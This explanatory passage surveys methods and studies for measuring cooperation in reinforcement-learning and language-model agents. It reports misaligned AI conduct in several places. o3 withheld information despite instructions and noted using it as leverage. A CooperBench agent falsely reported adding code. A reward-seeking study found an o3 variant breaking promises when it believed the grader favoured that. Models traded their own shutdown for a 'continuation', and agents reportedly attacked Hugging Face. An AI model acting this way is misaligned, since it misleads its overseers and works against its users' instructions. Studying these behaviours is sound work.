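A selfish agent can have several best responses that are equally good for it but not for others. Suppose the chance of another round with tit-for-tat is exactly two in three. An agent can expect to earn 9 whether it always cooperates or alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. The pair can expect 18 in total if the agent always cooperates, but only 15 if it alternates. An agent that always cooperates therefore scores 0 or +3, depending on which selfish policy the assessor compares it with.

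A cautious assessor can pick the tied policy that is best for the group. A positive score then means that no perfectly selfish agent would have produced a result this good for the group. The assessor can instead report the whole range from 0 to +3.

Neither solution helps with near-ties. Constant cooperation scores about +3 if the chance of another round is just below two in three, because alternating is then the better selfish policy by a tiny margin, but it scores 0 if the chance is just above. A small error in estimating this chance could therefore make an ordinary agent look generous. The assessor can catch such cases by reporting how much reward the agent gave up, which here is almost nothing.

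### Partners that learn or leave

A co-player with a fixed policy can still react to the agent. Tit-for-tat, for example, retaliates because retaliation is part of its policy. But an assessor who fixes the policy assumes that the co-player would have kept it with a selfish agent. In practice, the co-player might have learned from the experience and changed its policy, or stopped playing.

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* describes a made-up case in which Alice, a team leader, spends weeks teaching an AI assistant how to treat her colleagues, but it keeps sending curt messages and dividing work unfairly. The colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints, and Alice eventually abandons it. If we assumed, when setting the baseline, that Alice would tolerate a selfish assistant indefinitely, we would overrate or underrate that assistant, depending on what it did with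 the extra time.

In principle, the assessor can treat the way a partner learns as part of its policy, but the state of the game must then include everything the partner remembers. For tit-for-tat that is a single move, but a partner that remembers everything could be in any of more than a million states after ten rounds of a two-player game with two possible moves each. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) also point out, in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, that an adaptive agent's strategy may depend on the full history of play, so the number of examples needed to imitate it grows exponentially with the length of the game.

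It is reasonable to assume that co-players' policies stay fixed during a short encounter between agents that have finished training, but much less reasonable for a product with thousands of copies. One selfish driver hardly changes how other people drive, but a selfish program in every tenth car would. The unconditional cooperator in the example above may exist only because no one exploits it. An assessor with enough computing power could calculate one baseline with the co-players' policies fixed and another with the co-players allowed to retrain. A large gap between the two would show that the score depends heavily on assuming fixed policies.

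### Knowing the rewards and finding the best response

The assessor must know what the agent gains from each outcome to work out what a selfish agent would do. The program specifies these gains in a grid game, but two companies' purchasing agents are unlikely to disclose what a deal is worth to them. Loftin and colleagues therefore assume that payoffs are private, and add that it may be infeasible for people to describe their preferences fully in advance.

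Even an assessor who knows the rewards may have to choose which set to use. Under the reward exchange that Willis and colleagues study, a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by cooperating if each player passes half of its reward to the other. Cooperating with a cooperator then scores 0 if the assessor uses the rewards after the exchange, but +1 if the assessor uses the original rewards. A company that gave its agents better incentives could therefore lower their scores. The original rewards are better for comparing agents, while the rewards after the exchange are better for predicting what a selfish agent would do under that exchange.

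Barnett and colleagues call their measure simple to compute because the assessor only has to solve a problem with one decision-maker. That is easier than finding the equilibria of a game with many agents, but it still takes a lot of computation in a large environment. In practice, an assessor would train a selfish agent by reinforcement learning and hope that it came close to the best response.

If the selfish agent is poorly trained, the score can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent trained against tit-for-tat learns to defect in every round. The assessor would then give constant cooperation a score of +37 instead of +1. A similar error could easily occur in Externality Mushrooms, where agents trained with a full group missed the better selfish policy. An assessor who used one of those agents as the baseline might mistake ordinary self-interest for generosity.

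An assessor can quickly check the selfish baseline by comparing the two agents' own rewards. The agent that always cooperated with tit-for-tat earned 30 for itself, while the supposedly selfish agent earned only 14. The selfish agent wasn't playing a best response, so the assessor must keep training it. Passing this check doesn't prove that the baseline is right, since there may be a better selfish policy that neither agent has found.

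### Comparing an act with a default action

Designers of multi-agent systems were comparing an agent's contribution with a hypothetical alternative long before this proposal, mainly to train teams. When every member of a team receives the same reward, it is hard for any one of them to learn which of its actions helped. A difference reward isolates one member's contribution. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it as

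*D* = *r*(*s*, everyone's actions) − *r*(*s*, the same actions, but with the agent's replaced by a default)

where *r* is the team's reward and *s* is the state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that removes the agent altogether. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a closely related reward "Wonderful Life", and explains that the subtraction takes out some of the noise of all the other agents' activity.

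The highway example shows how this baseline differs from a selfish one. If the traveller stays at home, the total for the other five is 399. Taking the link raises the total to 552, so the difference reward is −153. Taking the highway raises it to 524, so the reward is −125. Both rewards are negative because any additional traveller adds to the congestion. Giving up the link for the highway therefore counts as harmful when the baseline is staying at home, even though it is helpful compared with driving selfishly.

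Yet the gap between the two routes is 28 under either baseline. The amount the assessor subtracts depends on the other agents and on the alternative chosen as the baseline, but not on what the traveller does, so it can't change which route scores best. Foerster and colleagues rely on the same fact when they say that any action that improves the difference reward also improves the team's reward. A designer who only wants to train an agent can therefore choose a baseline for convenience. But the baseline determines where zero is, so an assessor can't choose it for convenience when classifying acts as cooperative or uncooperative.

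The choice of default action therefore matters, and Foerster and colleagues warn that it can be difficult. In the stag hunt, a hunter who joins a stag hunter scores +5 if the default is hunting hare, but 0 if the default is hunting stag. Many settings have an obvious default, such as standing still, but even standing still isn't neutral in the middle of a road. A selfish best response follows from the game's payoffs, apart from ties, so it doesn't depend on which action a designer thinks of as doing nothing. However, finding it may take a whole training run, whereas a difference reward takes one additional simulation for each agent.

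Foerster and colleagues compare an agent's action with an average over the actions it could have taken, so they do not need to choose a default action. During training, a program called a critic estimates the team's future reward for each possible action, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The average weights each estimate by how likely the agent was to take that action. In a version of the video game StarCraft, this method significantly improved average performance over other methods of the same type. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* uses a similar comparison called "Aristocrat utility".

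Comparing an agent's actions with its own average behaviour would be a poor way to certify it, because every agent's expected score is zero. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time with a partner that always cooperates, and the team's reward is the sum of their payoffs, which is 6 when the agent cooperates and 5 when it defects. The average is 5.5, so the agent scores +0.5 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. An agent that always cooperates has an average of 6 and scores 0 every time. This is harmless in training, where the aim is to improve on the agent's usual behaviour, but a buyer can't learn from the score whether that behaviour was good.

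### Comparing the partner's payoff with an equilibrium

Altruistic regret measures how far the partner's payoff, rather than the agent's own, falls short of what the partner would get in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner. An equilibrium is efficient here if no other equilibrium is better for both players. Lower regret is better, and negative regret means the partner did better than in the benchmark equilibrium. Loftin and colleagues introduced the measure, and *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* applied it to AI assistants.

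The benchmark is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and 4 in the stag hunt. The table compares three baselines, with defecting as the default action in the prisoner's dilemma and hunting hare as the default in the stag hunt.

| Focal agent's act | Score against a selfish agent | Score against the default action | Altruistic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | +1 | +1 | −2 |
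| Cooperates with a defector | +3 | +3 | −4 |
| Defects on a cooperator | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defects on a defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hunts stag beside a stag hunter | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Hunts hare beside a stag hunter | −5 | 0 | 4 |
| Hunts stag beside a hare hunter | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Hunts hare beside a hare hunter | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Altruistic regret distinguishes defecting on a cooperator from defecting on a defector, which matters to someone worried about exploitation. Defecting on a cooperator leaves the partner with a payoff of 0, which is worse than it would get in equilibrium, while defecting on a defector leaves it with exactly the equilibrium payoff. A measure that compares behaviour with what a selfish agent would have done gives both acts a score of 0, because a selfish agent would have defected either way.

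An agent can have regret because of its partner's choice. A partner that hunts hare gets 3, which is 1 below the benchmark, whatever the agent does. The agent can't reduce this regret in the current round, although it might persuade the partner to hunt stag in later rounds.

Altruistic regret works better than a selfish baseline when the partner adapts, because the assessor compares what the partner actually received with a fixed number and doesn't have to guess how the partner would have treated a different agent. The assessor still needs to know the partner's payoffs, and needs both players' payoffs to find the equilibria. The calculation leaves out the focal agent's own sacrifice, so an agent that accepts any terms its partner proposes could have very low altruistic regret and be useless to its owner.

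Loftin and colleagues study this measure for partners that are both "consistent" and "compatible". A consistent partner does nearly as well on average as it would have done by always taking the best single action. Partners are compatible if two of them playing together do about as well as in some efficient equilibrium. An agent that meets such a partner for the first time can still fail, because the partners may rely on conventions the agent doesn't know, such as a sequence of opening moves that signals what each of them wants.

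In their solution, the agent learns from recordings of the partners playing each other. It imitates them just long enough to reach an efficient pattern of play, then commits to a strategy that gives a consistent partner no reason to settle for less. They call this strategy "coercive", but the partner should end up about as well off as it would be playing with another of these partners.

Unless the partners are both consistent and compatible, altruistic regret may reflect the partners more than the agent. Consistent partners who aren't compatible may settle into an inefficient pattern, and Loftin and colleagues prove that in some such populations even unlimited data won't teach an agent to minimise its regret. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* points out that a partner who is compatible but not consistent could punish the agent for the rest of the game for a single mistake.

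## How is cooperation tested in language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a text-generating model connected to software that describes a situation to the model and carries out the actions the model writes. Unlike an agent in a grid game, it has no stated reward function. Developers use rewards to train language models, but those rewards don't specify what a crate of apples or an evening with friends is worth to the agent. A prompt can tell the agent to earn as many coins as possible, but the agent may not try. This makes it hard to say what a self-interested agent would have done in its place.

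Testers have to choose the setting and the score themselves. Their choices affect whether a result reflects the agent's capabilities (what it can do) or its propensities (what it tends to do). For example, an agent that ignores a request for help may be unwilling to help, or may have lost track of the request.

### A contest in finding mutual gains

The Concordia contest ran in late 2024 in a text-based simulator. A program called the Game Master sends each agent a description of what it can see, then determines the result of what the agent tries to do. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published in December 2025, describes the method and results. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The paper extends their definition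 to cooperative intelligence, which requires mutual gains with many different co-players.

The contest used five kinds of setting. Merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike for higher wages, and friends with different favourite pubs tried to meet at the same one. The elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants in a reality show played small games that included the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers kept the final ones secret.

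The organisers mixed the focal agent with their own background agents in two ways. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the focal agent were the majority, which tested whether a cooperative group stayed stable and could resist exploitation. In "visitor" scenarios, the focal agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others cooperated and fit in with them.

The organisers describe the scoring in two ways. In the general protocol, the score depends on the proportion of agents in the scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies. The designers sorted strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones when they built the settings, so they can recognise the cooperative ones without comparing one character's welfare with another's. In the account of the contest, a language model scored the outcome for each agent, and the organisers treated an agent's own return as a measure of its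 cooperation. They justify this by saying that the settings are designed so that an agent has to cooperate skilfully to do well.

These two scores can differ. Suppose a crate of fruit is worth 2 coins to the seller and 5 to the buyer. Any price in between benefits both, but the seller gains 1 coin at a price of 3 and 2 coins at a price of 4. Both deals are equally cooperative by the first method, while the second gives the seller a higher score at a price of 4. Under either method, a selfish agent with enough skill could do as well as a generous one, so the contest mainly tests capability.

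Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. All ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and the teams could write only the surrounding software, such as an agent's memory and the steps it reasons through. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline the organisers call the rational agent. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

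If a score of 1 represents the most that one agent could get, full cooperation may score well below 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate would each score 0.6, because they each get a payoff of 3 and only a player who exploits the other gets the top payoff of 5. A score of 0.426 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents missed more than half of the available cooperation.

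The rankings also depended on who was playing. The organisers ranked the agents by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. The leader of the first stage was 24 points ahead of the fourth-placed agent, which on the usual scale means winning about 53% of their encounters. In the final, the top five agents and the baseline played one another. The agent that had placed fourth in the first stage won, and the former leader came last by Elo, although three other ranking methods put it fourth.

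The results are weak evidence about the models that companies use now, since Gemma 2 was small even for 2024 and sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. A low score could mean that an agent chose not to cooperate, negotiated badly or wrote nonsense. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios.

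### Unwilling or unable?

To separate these explanations, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents in a setting where helping is easy. Ten agents start with different shares of 100 pieces of information, and each always has two tasks that need four pieces apiece. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Over twenty rounds, agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. A sender keeps a copy and neither gains nor loses by sending. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

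An agent that cares only about its own tasks has no direct reason to send or withhold what another agent requests, so several selfish policies are equally good for it. If an assessor's baseline is the policy among these that is best for the group, answering a request scores zero and ignoring it scores below zero. The experiment therefore tests whether agents follow an instruction to cooperate, but provides little evidence about whether they would give anything up to do so.

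The researchers measured response rate and pipeline efficiency separately. The response rate is the share of requests that get a truthful answer, and it can exceed 100% if agents also send pieces that nobody requested. Pipeline efficiency is the share of tasks an agent submits out of those for which it already has every piece. The researchers also ran versions in which the software made all the requests and agents had to answer them. In other versions, the software answered all the requests, and agents only had to ask and submit.

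The April 2026 study tested eight models from 2025. All ten agents in a run used the same model. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the 204 completed by a simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately.

| Model | Tasks completed | Response rate | Pipeline efficiency | Tasks completed, automatic requests | Tasks completed, automatic answers |
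|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 108% | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 88% | 90% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 95% | 95% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 52% | 90% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 45% | 95% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 66% | 68% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 60% | 45% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 77% | 11% | 30% | 14% |

The evidence of unwillingness to cooperate is strongest for OpenAI's o3. It was able to ask for information and submit tasks, since it completed 95% of the possible tasks when the software supplied the answers, but it completed only 15% when its copies had to answer one another. The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and 39% of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. One described information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude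 Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. The researchers acknowledge that the notes may be rationalisations of a model's choices rather than their cause.

It is less clear that o3 had nothing to gain. An agent gains nothing by withholding if its partners answer requests regardless, but o3's partners were copies of o3, and an agent whose partners haggle may do better by haggling too. Even so, o3 had clear instructions to put the group's revenue first.

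Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling, on much weaker evidence. In ordinary play it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained the language of withholding. An appendix gives its response rate as 70.5% for what appear to be the same runs, so this figure is uncertain. When requests were automatic, its pipeline efficiency fell from 95% to 61%. Withholding can't explain this drop, because o3-mini already had every piece it needed for these tasks. The software sent requests to every listed holder, and o3-mini may have been unable to handle so many messages. Its pipeline efficiency also fell, to 47%, when the researchers doubled the number of agents in ordinary play.

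The attempted remedies don't sort the models neatly either. Paying an agent a tenth of a task's value for each piece it sent nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. But the payment may not have worked mainly by making o3 more willing, since its response rate rose only from 60% to 69%, while its pipeline efficiency rose from 45% to 77%. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers also class as unwilling, improved more when the prompt spelled out what to do (99%) than when it was paid (75%).

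The paper's main claim is that capability does not predict cooperation. It reports a correlation of 0.16 between a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and the number of tasks the model completed. But only eight models were tested, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The comparison between o3 and the weaker o3-mini still shows that a more capable model can do worse at this task.

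### Where joint work breaks down

Willingness to cooperate matters less when agents share a goal. In *CooperBench*, from January 2026, two agents each add a feature to the same software library. They work on separate copies and can message each other. A program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. The benchmark has 652 tasks from twelve open-source libraries.

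The study tested pairs of agents using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two Qwen3 models, and compared each pair with a single agent that had to build both features. Pairs had a 30% lower success rate on average. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent. In a small experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

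This comparison rules out a simple lack of programming skill as the cause of the gap. But an agent working alone can also see all the code, so some of the gap may come from working on separate copies, which would make the job harder for people too.

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps messaging each other. In most models, this significantly reduced clashes between edits, but it made no significant difference to the success rate. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values that their functions should use.

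The researchers examined 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent acted as if its partner's work did not exist, though the partner had described it. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, and in the other 26% communication failed, for example because a question went unanswered. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged code did not contain the check. This could be a failure of memory or skill, or a tendency to claim success too readily, and the final code would look the same in each case.

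Yang and colleagues built COOP², which first appeared in March 2026, to locate such failures more systematically. It records every agent's plans, messages, actions and interruptions, along with the progress of each task. It also records whether an agent is thinking, waiting, acting or dealing with an interruption. Each task can require a certain number of agents, and it can require them to be in the right place, act at the same time and have the necessary tools. When a team fails to mine iron, an assessor can therefore see whether an agent was too far away or lacked the right pickaxe.

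They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 4 Scout in teams of three and six. The table shows averages over five runs for three GPT-5.4 agents that gathered resources and made tools within a time limit. A shortfall of 0 means every attempt met the requirement in full.

| | No messages | One agent leads | Agents speak in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| Steps completed | 100 | 68 | 54 |
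| Score per step | 8.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Shortfall in tools and other prerequisites | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Shortfall in position | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Communication made these agents better at meeting the requirements of the tasks they attempted, but much worse at the game. Talking left fewer steps for acting, which explains only some of the loss, because the score per step also fell by more than half. Yang and colleagues observe that agents speaking in turn tend to follow the earlier speakers and are less likely to move on to more valuable resources.

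A low shortfall can therefore be misleading. A team that collects only wood never lacks an advanced tool because it never needs one, just as the warehouse robots that hardly moved almost never blocked each other. Six GPT-5.4 agents that spoke in turn had no shortfall in prerequisites but scored 35, compared with 691 for six that did not communicate.

The record is more useful for tracing a particular fault. With a leader, three GPT-5.4-mini agents had a prerequisite shortfall of 0.57, compared with 0.11 for GPT-5.4. The leader sometimes assigned workers tasks they did not yet have the tools for, and the workers tried anyway. An assessor who looked only at the failed attempts might blame the workers for the leader's planning mistake.

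### Reasoning or repeating a familiar pattern

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many books and web pages, so a model may repeat the usual discussion of it without working out what its payoffs imply. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (March 2026) tested this by giving altered versions of the game to Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

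The original game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 2 each. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator gets 1. One variant changes the payoffs to those of a stag hunt. Another keeps the payoffs but renames the moves "stag" and "hare". A model that works from the payoffs should play the renamed game as it played the original, but one that relies on familiar words may choose "stag" because people praise that choice in the stag hunt.

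They altered rock-paper-scissors in similar ways. In one version, a win or loss between rock and paper counts three times as much as usual. Scissors is never involved in these tripled results, so the equilibrium shifts from playing each move a third of the time to playing scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. A model that still played each move equally often would probably be following the rule for the familiar game.

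In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, most models quickly learned to defect against an opponent that always defected, and scored about 30 of the 32 points possible against it over 16 rounds. Against copies of themselves, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 and Llama 3.3 scored 64, which means they cooperated in every round. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 averaged between about 31 and 49, depending on the prompt.

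A perfect record of cooperation is hard to interpret because the models may have given weight to the other player's payoff, repeated advice from their training text or expected retaliation if they defected. The altered games help test the second possibility. In those games, Georgousis and colleagues report weaknesses in how the models respond to incentives and generalise to a changed game. These weaknesses are a reason for caution about cooperation rates in the standard version, but they don't show that memorised play explains any particular model's rate.

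### Testing the parts

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that testers should stop relying on such games to judge agents. She says the classic games are too simple for their results to apply to real settings, and that complex games make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models also respond strongly to how a tester words the game, and they may recognise that they are being tested.

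Her most worrying case is an agent that cooperates because it is not competent enough to pursue a goal of its own. A tester could mistake this for evidence of safety, and a more capable successor might behave differently. The peaceful agents in Gathering that had not learned to aim would have misled a tester in the same way.

Tilli proposes studying one at a time the properties that make up cooperative behaviour. This requires research on how each property affects the outcomes of interactions between agents, and research that measures the extent to which a given agent has it. As an example of the first, she cites a 2024 study in which agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

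Her list contains 27 properties in five groups:

- **Motives**, such as altruism, spite and how much the agent values the future.
- **Models of itself and others**, such as whether it can predict what others will do and judge whom to trust.
- **Communication and commitments**, including trustworthiness, persuasion, threats and deception.
- **Norms**, such as whether it recognises social rules, follows them and penalises those who break them.
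- **Strategy**, including how consistently it pursues goals and how easily others can exploit it.

Tilli makes no claim about which of the listed properties are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use it. An agent that is hard to exploit would be valuable to its owner but might seriously harm anyone it suspected of cheating. Persuasiveness, the main skill separating the best Concordia agents from the baseline, could also help an agent talk a partner into a bad deal.

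Many of the properties can be either capabilities or propensities, which call for different tests. Tilli gives the example of deception, where an agent may be able to deceive without tending to do so. For trustworthiness, a tester could check whether an agent can keep a promise by giving it one that is easy to keep and requires no sacrifice, then check whether it tends to keep promises by giving it something to gain from breaking one. Nobody ran these two tests separately in CooperBench, so it is hard to classify its broken commitments as failures of capability or propensity. Propensities may also be less stable than capabilities, since developers currently train most models to be helpful and harmless, and future agents trained for other purposes may behave differently.

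Agents that each have good properties can still get a bad result together. Two agents could keep every promise and resist every attempt to exploit them, yet get nothing in the A-or-B game because one maximises the sum of the payoffs and the other maximises the smallest payoff. Tilli therefore still sees a use for simulated scenarios, to check whether agents with known properties interact as predicted.

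Tilli also acknowledges that the approach may be sensitive to how testers specify the properties. If they leave out an important one or define it badly, earlier results might become obsolete. This is a serious problem even for simple properties. If trustworthiness means never breaking a promise, an agent that makes no promises is perfectly trustworthy. Tilli's description adds that the agent should keep its commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off. Similarly, if being hard to exploit means never accepting a bad deal, an agent can achieve it by refusing every deal.

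The same problem affects willingness to share information, which Yadav and colleagues designed a setting to isolate. Of the eight models, o3-mini ranks second by the share of requests it answered in ordinary play but seventh by the number of tasks completed when requests were automatic.

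## Does it matter why a system cooperates?

People who call a system "genuinely cooperative" usually mean that it gives weight to others' interests, not just that it behaved cooperatively. This matters in practice mainly because it affects what the system will do in situations nobody has tested. Three agents can have the same record of cooperation even though one values its partner's welfare, another cooperates because it benefits from doing so, and a third cooperates by accident or because it can't do anything else.

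### Three agents with the same record

Suppose a caring agent, a selfish agent and an unskilled agent each play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner that uses tit-for-tat, with a nine in ten chance of another round after each round. The caring agent values its partner's reward 0.8 times as much as its own. The selfish agent values only its own reward, and the unskilled agent never learned to defect. All three cooperate in every round, so an assessor could watch them indefinitely without telling them apart.

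The assessor can learn more by changing the game. One change is to announce the last round, so that tit-for-tat can't retaliate if the agent defects in that round. Another is to subtract 1 from the agent's payoff for each cooperative move.

| Situation | Caring agent | Selfish agent | Unskilled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rounds likely, no fee | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| More rounds likely, fee of 1 | Cooperates | Alternates, defecting first | Cooperates |
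| Last round, no fee | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Last round, fee of 1 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

With the fee, steady cooperation earns the selfish agent an expected total of 20, while alternating earns about 21.6. In the last round, the caring agent values cooperating at 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 and defecting at 5, so it stops cooperating once the fee exceeds 0.4. An assessor who finds the fee at which the agent stops cooperating can calculate its welfare weight as (2 + fee) ÷ 3.

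The unskilled agent looks the most devoted of the three, and believing that it is would be the mistake Tilli warned about. An agent that valued its partner's reward more than its own would also keep paying the fee. To tell these two apart, the assessor could replace the partner with a program that makes the same moves but gains nothing from them. An agent that cooperated for its partner's sake would then defect in the last round if it understood the change, while the unskilled agent would keep cooperating.

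Comparing a system with a self-interested baseline only partly shows why it cooperates, because an agent that cooperates in the last round without a fee scores +1 whether it is caring or unskilled.

### Raising the price of help

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, turned this idea into an experiment. They took the method from animal research, where experimenters make an animal work harder and harder for a reward and note when it stops. They reasoned that an agent that helps for moral reasons should be less sensitive to how much it must sacrifice to help. It should still respond to the sacrifice required for morally neutral behaviour, because otherwise it may just be inflexible.

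In their game, a tall agent and a short agent gather fruit. The tall agent can pick from trees and shrubs and benefits from any fruit, but it can't tell red from yellow. The short agent benefits only from yellow fruit and can't reach the trees. The researchers counted a helping event when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. To make helping a greater sacrifice, they put a desert between the yellow and red fruit, so a tall agent that crosses it to help spends time where there is nothing to eat.

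Three tall agents were trained with a penalty for getting ahead of the short agent. The penalty was the tall agent's recent lead in rewards multiplied by 0.75 for agent A, 0.5 for agent B and 0.25 for agent C. Training deserts ranged from size 0 to size 15. Test deserts went up to size 20, and nearly all were sizes not used in training, so the agents had to adapt to new trade-offs.

Helping declined as the desert widened. Agent A consistently helped more than agent B, and agent C stopped helping altogether once the desert grew wider. This order matches the penalties, so the test detected a difference in motivation that the researchers had built in. But they drew no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, because they hadn't tested how the agents responded when morally neutral behaviour carried a penalty. They thought these agents would probably act the same if the short agent were gone.

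Even the complete test would not distinguish between some motives. The penalty gave the tall agents a reason to avoid being ahead, which differs from valuing the short agent's welfare, and they could also have reduced the penalty by eating less. An assessor could distinguish the two motives by letting the short agent get ahead, because an agent penalized only for being ahead would then have no reason to help.

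*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five language models in seven settings where one AI agent could help another. Claude Opus 4.8 helped more when it gave up less by doing so. We would expect this if the model gives some weight to other agents' interests, but also if it helps out of habit when nothing else needs doing.

The models ranked differently depending on the kind of help. In one setting, an agent's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and a second agent can't make progress unless the first gives up some of its places. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up places, but it almost never comforted an agent that had received abusive comments on its work. Opus 4.8 comforted such agents most often but was among the less willing to give up places. The five models' rates in the queue setting differed by at most 17 percentage points, so the reversal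 is only partial. A language model gives up very little by offering kind words, so a test that counts them may not predict what the model will do when helping requires a sacrifice.

### As a means or for their own sake

Cassel and colleagues define welfare regard as considering others "for their own sake", but claim to measure only apparent regard, since a model might share resources to serve some larger goal. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* tries to separate these motives by experiment. In its simulated world, a model earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep. If its balance falls below zero, the model shuts down permanently. The model chooses between packages that determine what it and another model receive.

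A model might give up credits for another only because it expects a favour in return, so the researchers varied the circumstances. If a model is more generous when future partners will see its choices, some of its generosity is probably meant to build its reputation. If it treats two equally useful partners differently, their usefulness to it can't fully explain how it treats them.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to its partner's credits when its choices were public. It often accepted its own shutdown so that its "continuation" could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", although the prompts differed only in that word. Claude Fable 5.1 valued most partners' credits as highly as its own, and making its choices public changed little. But it was more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner tended to spend its spare credits on video games. The researchers conclude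 that Fable's cooperation is largely non-instrumental, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the model gains, and that Sol's is a mixture.

The researchers attribute Sol's sacrifice for its continuation to concern for others, but if the model treats a continuation as itself, the choice is self-interested. The same ambiguity arises in real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Cassel and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that some agents sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. They may have cared about the other agents, or they may have regarded the whole group as one self, a motive that would not extend to helping a stranger.

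These dispositions also seem easy to change. When the prompt described the situation as a repeated evaluation scored by a model's average credits, Sol became much less generous and Fable began to favour its own copies. The researchers doubt that results from one such setting will predict behaviour in another.

A language model may cooperate in order to score well with its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of a late version on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The copy taught that the grader rewards finishing the task broke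 an explicit promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. If the grader and the leaders had both wanted honesty, nobody could have learned this by watching the model keep its promises. These were intermediate versions, not the o3 that customers used, so the percentages are weak evidence of how any product behaves.

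### How people judge help

Wu and colleagues tested whether people judge help by intention as well as by results. They showed participants animations in which a red figure tries to reach a star in time and a blue figure, which can move boxes, tries to help or hinder it. In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 scenarios. Separate groups of 50 judged what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue, how much effort blue made, and how responsible blue was for the outcome.

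The researchers then predicted the responsibility ratings from the other groups' answers. A second experiment, with 150 people and 24 scenarios, included cases where blue pretended to help. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Basis for the prediction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
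| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Participants held blue more responsible for red's success if red couldn't have managed alone. They gave blue little credit when red succeeded despite blue's attempt to get in the way. Participants disagreed somewhat, which the averages don't show. The combined model best fit 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment but only 14 of the 50 in the second.

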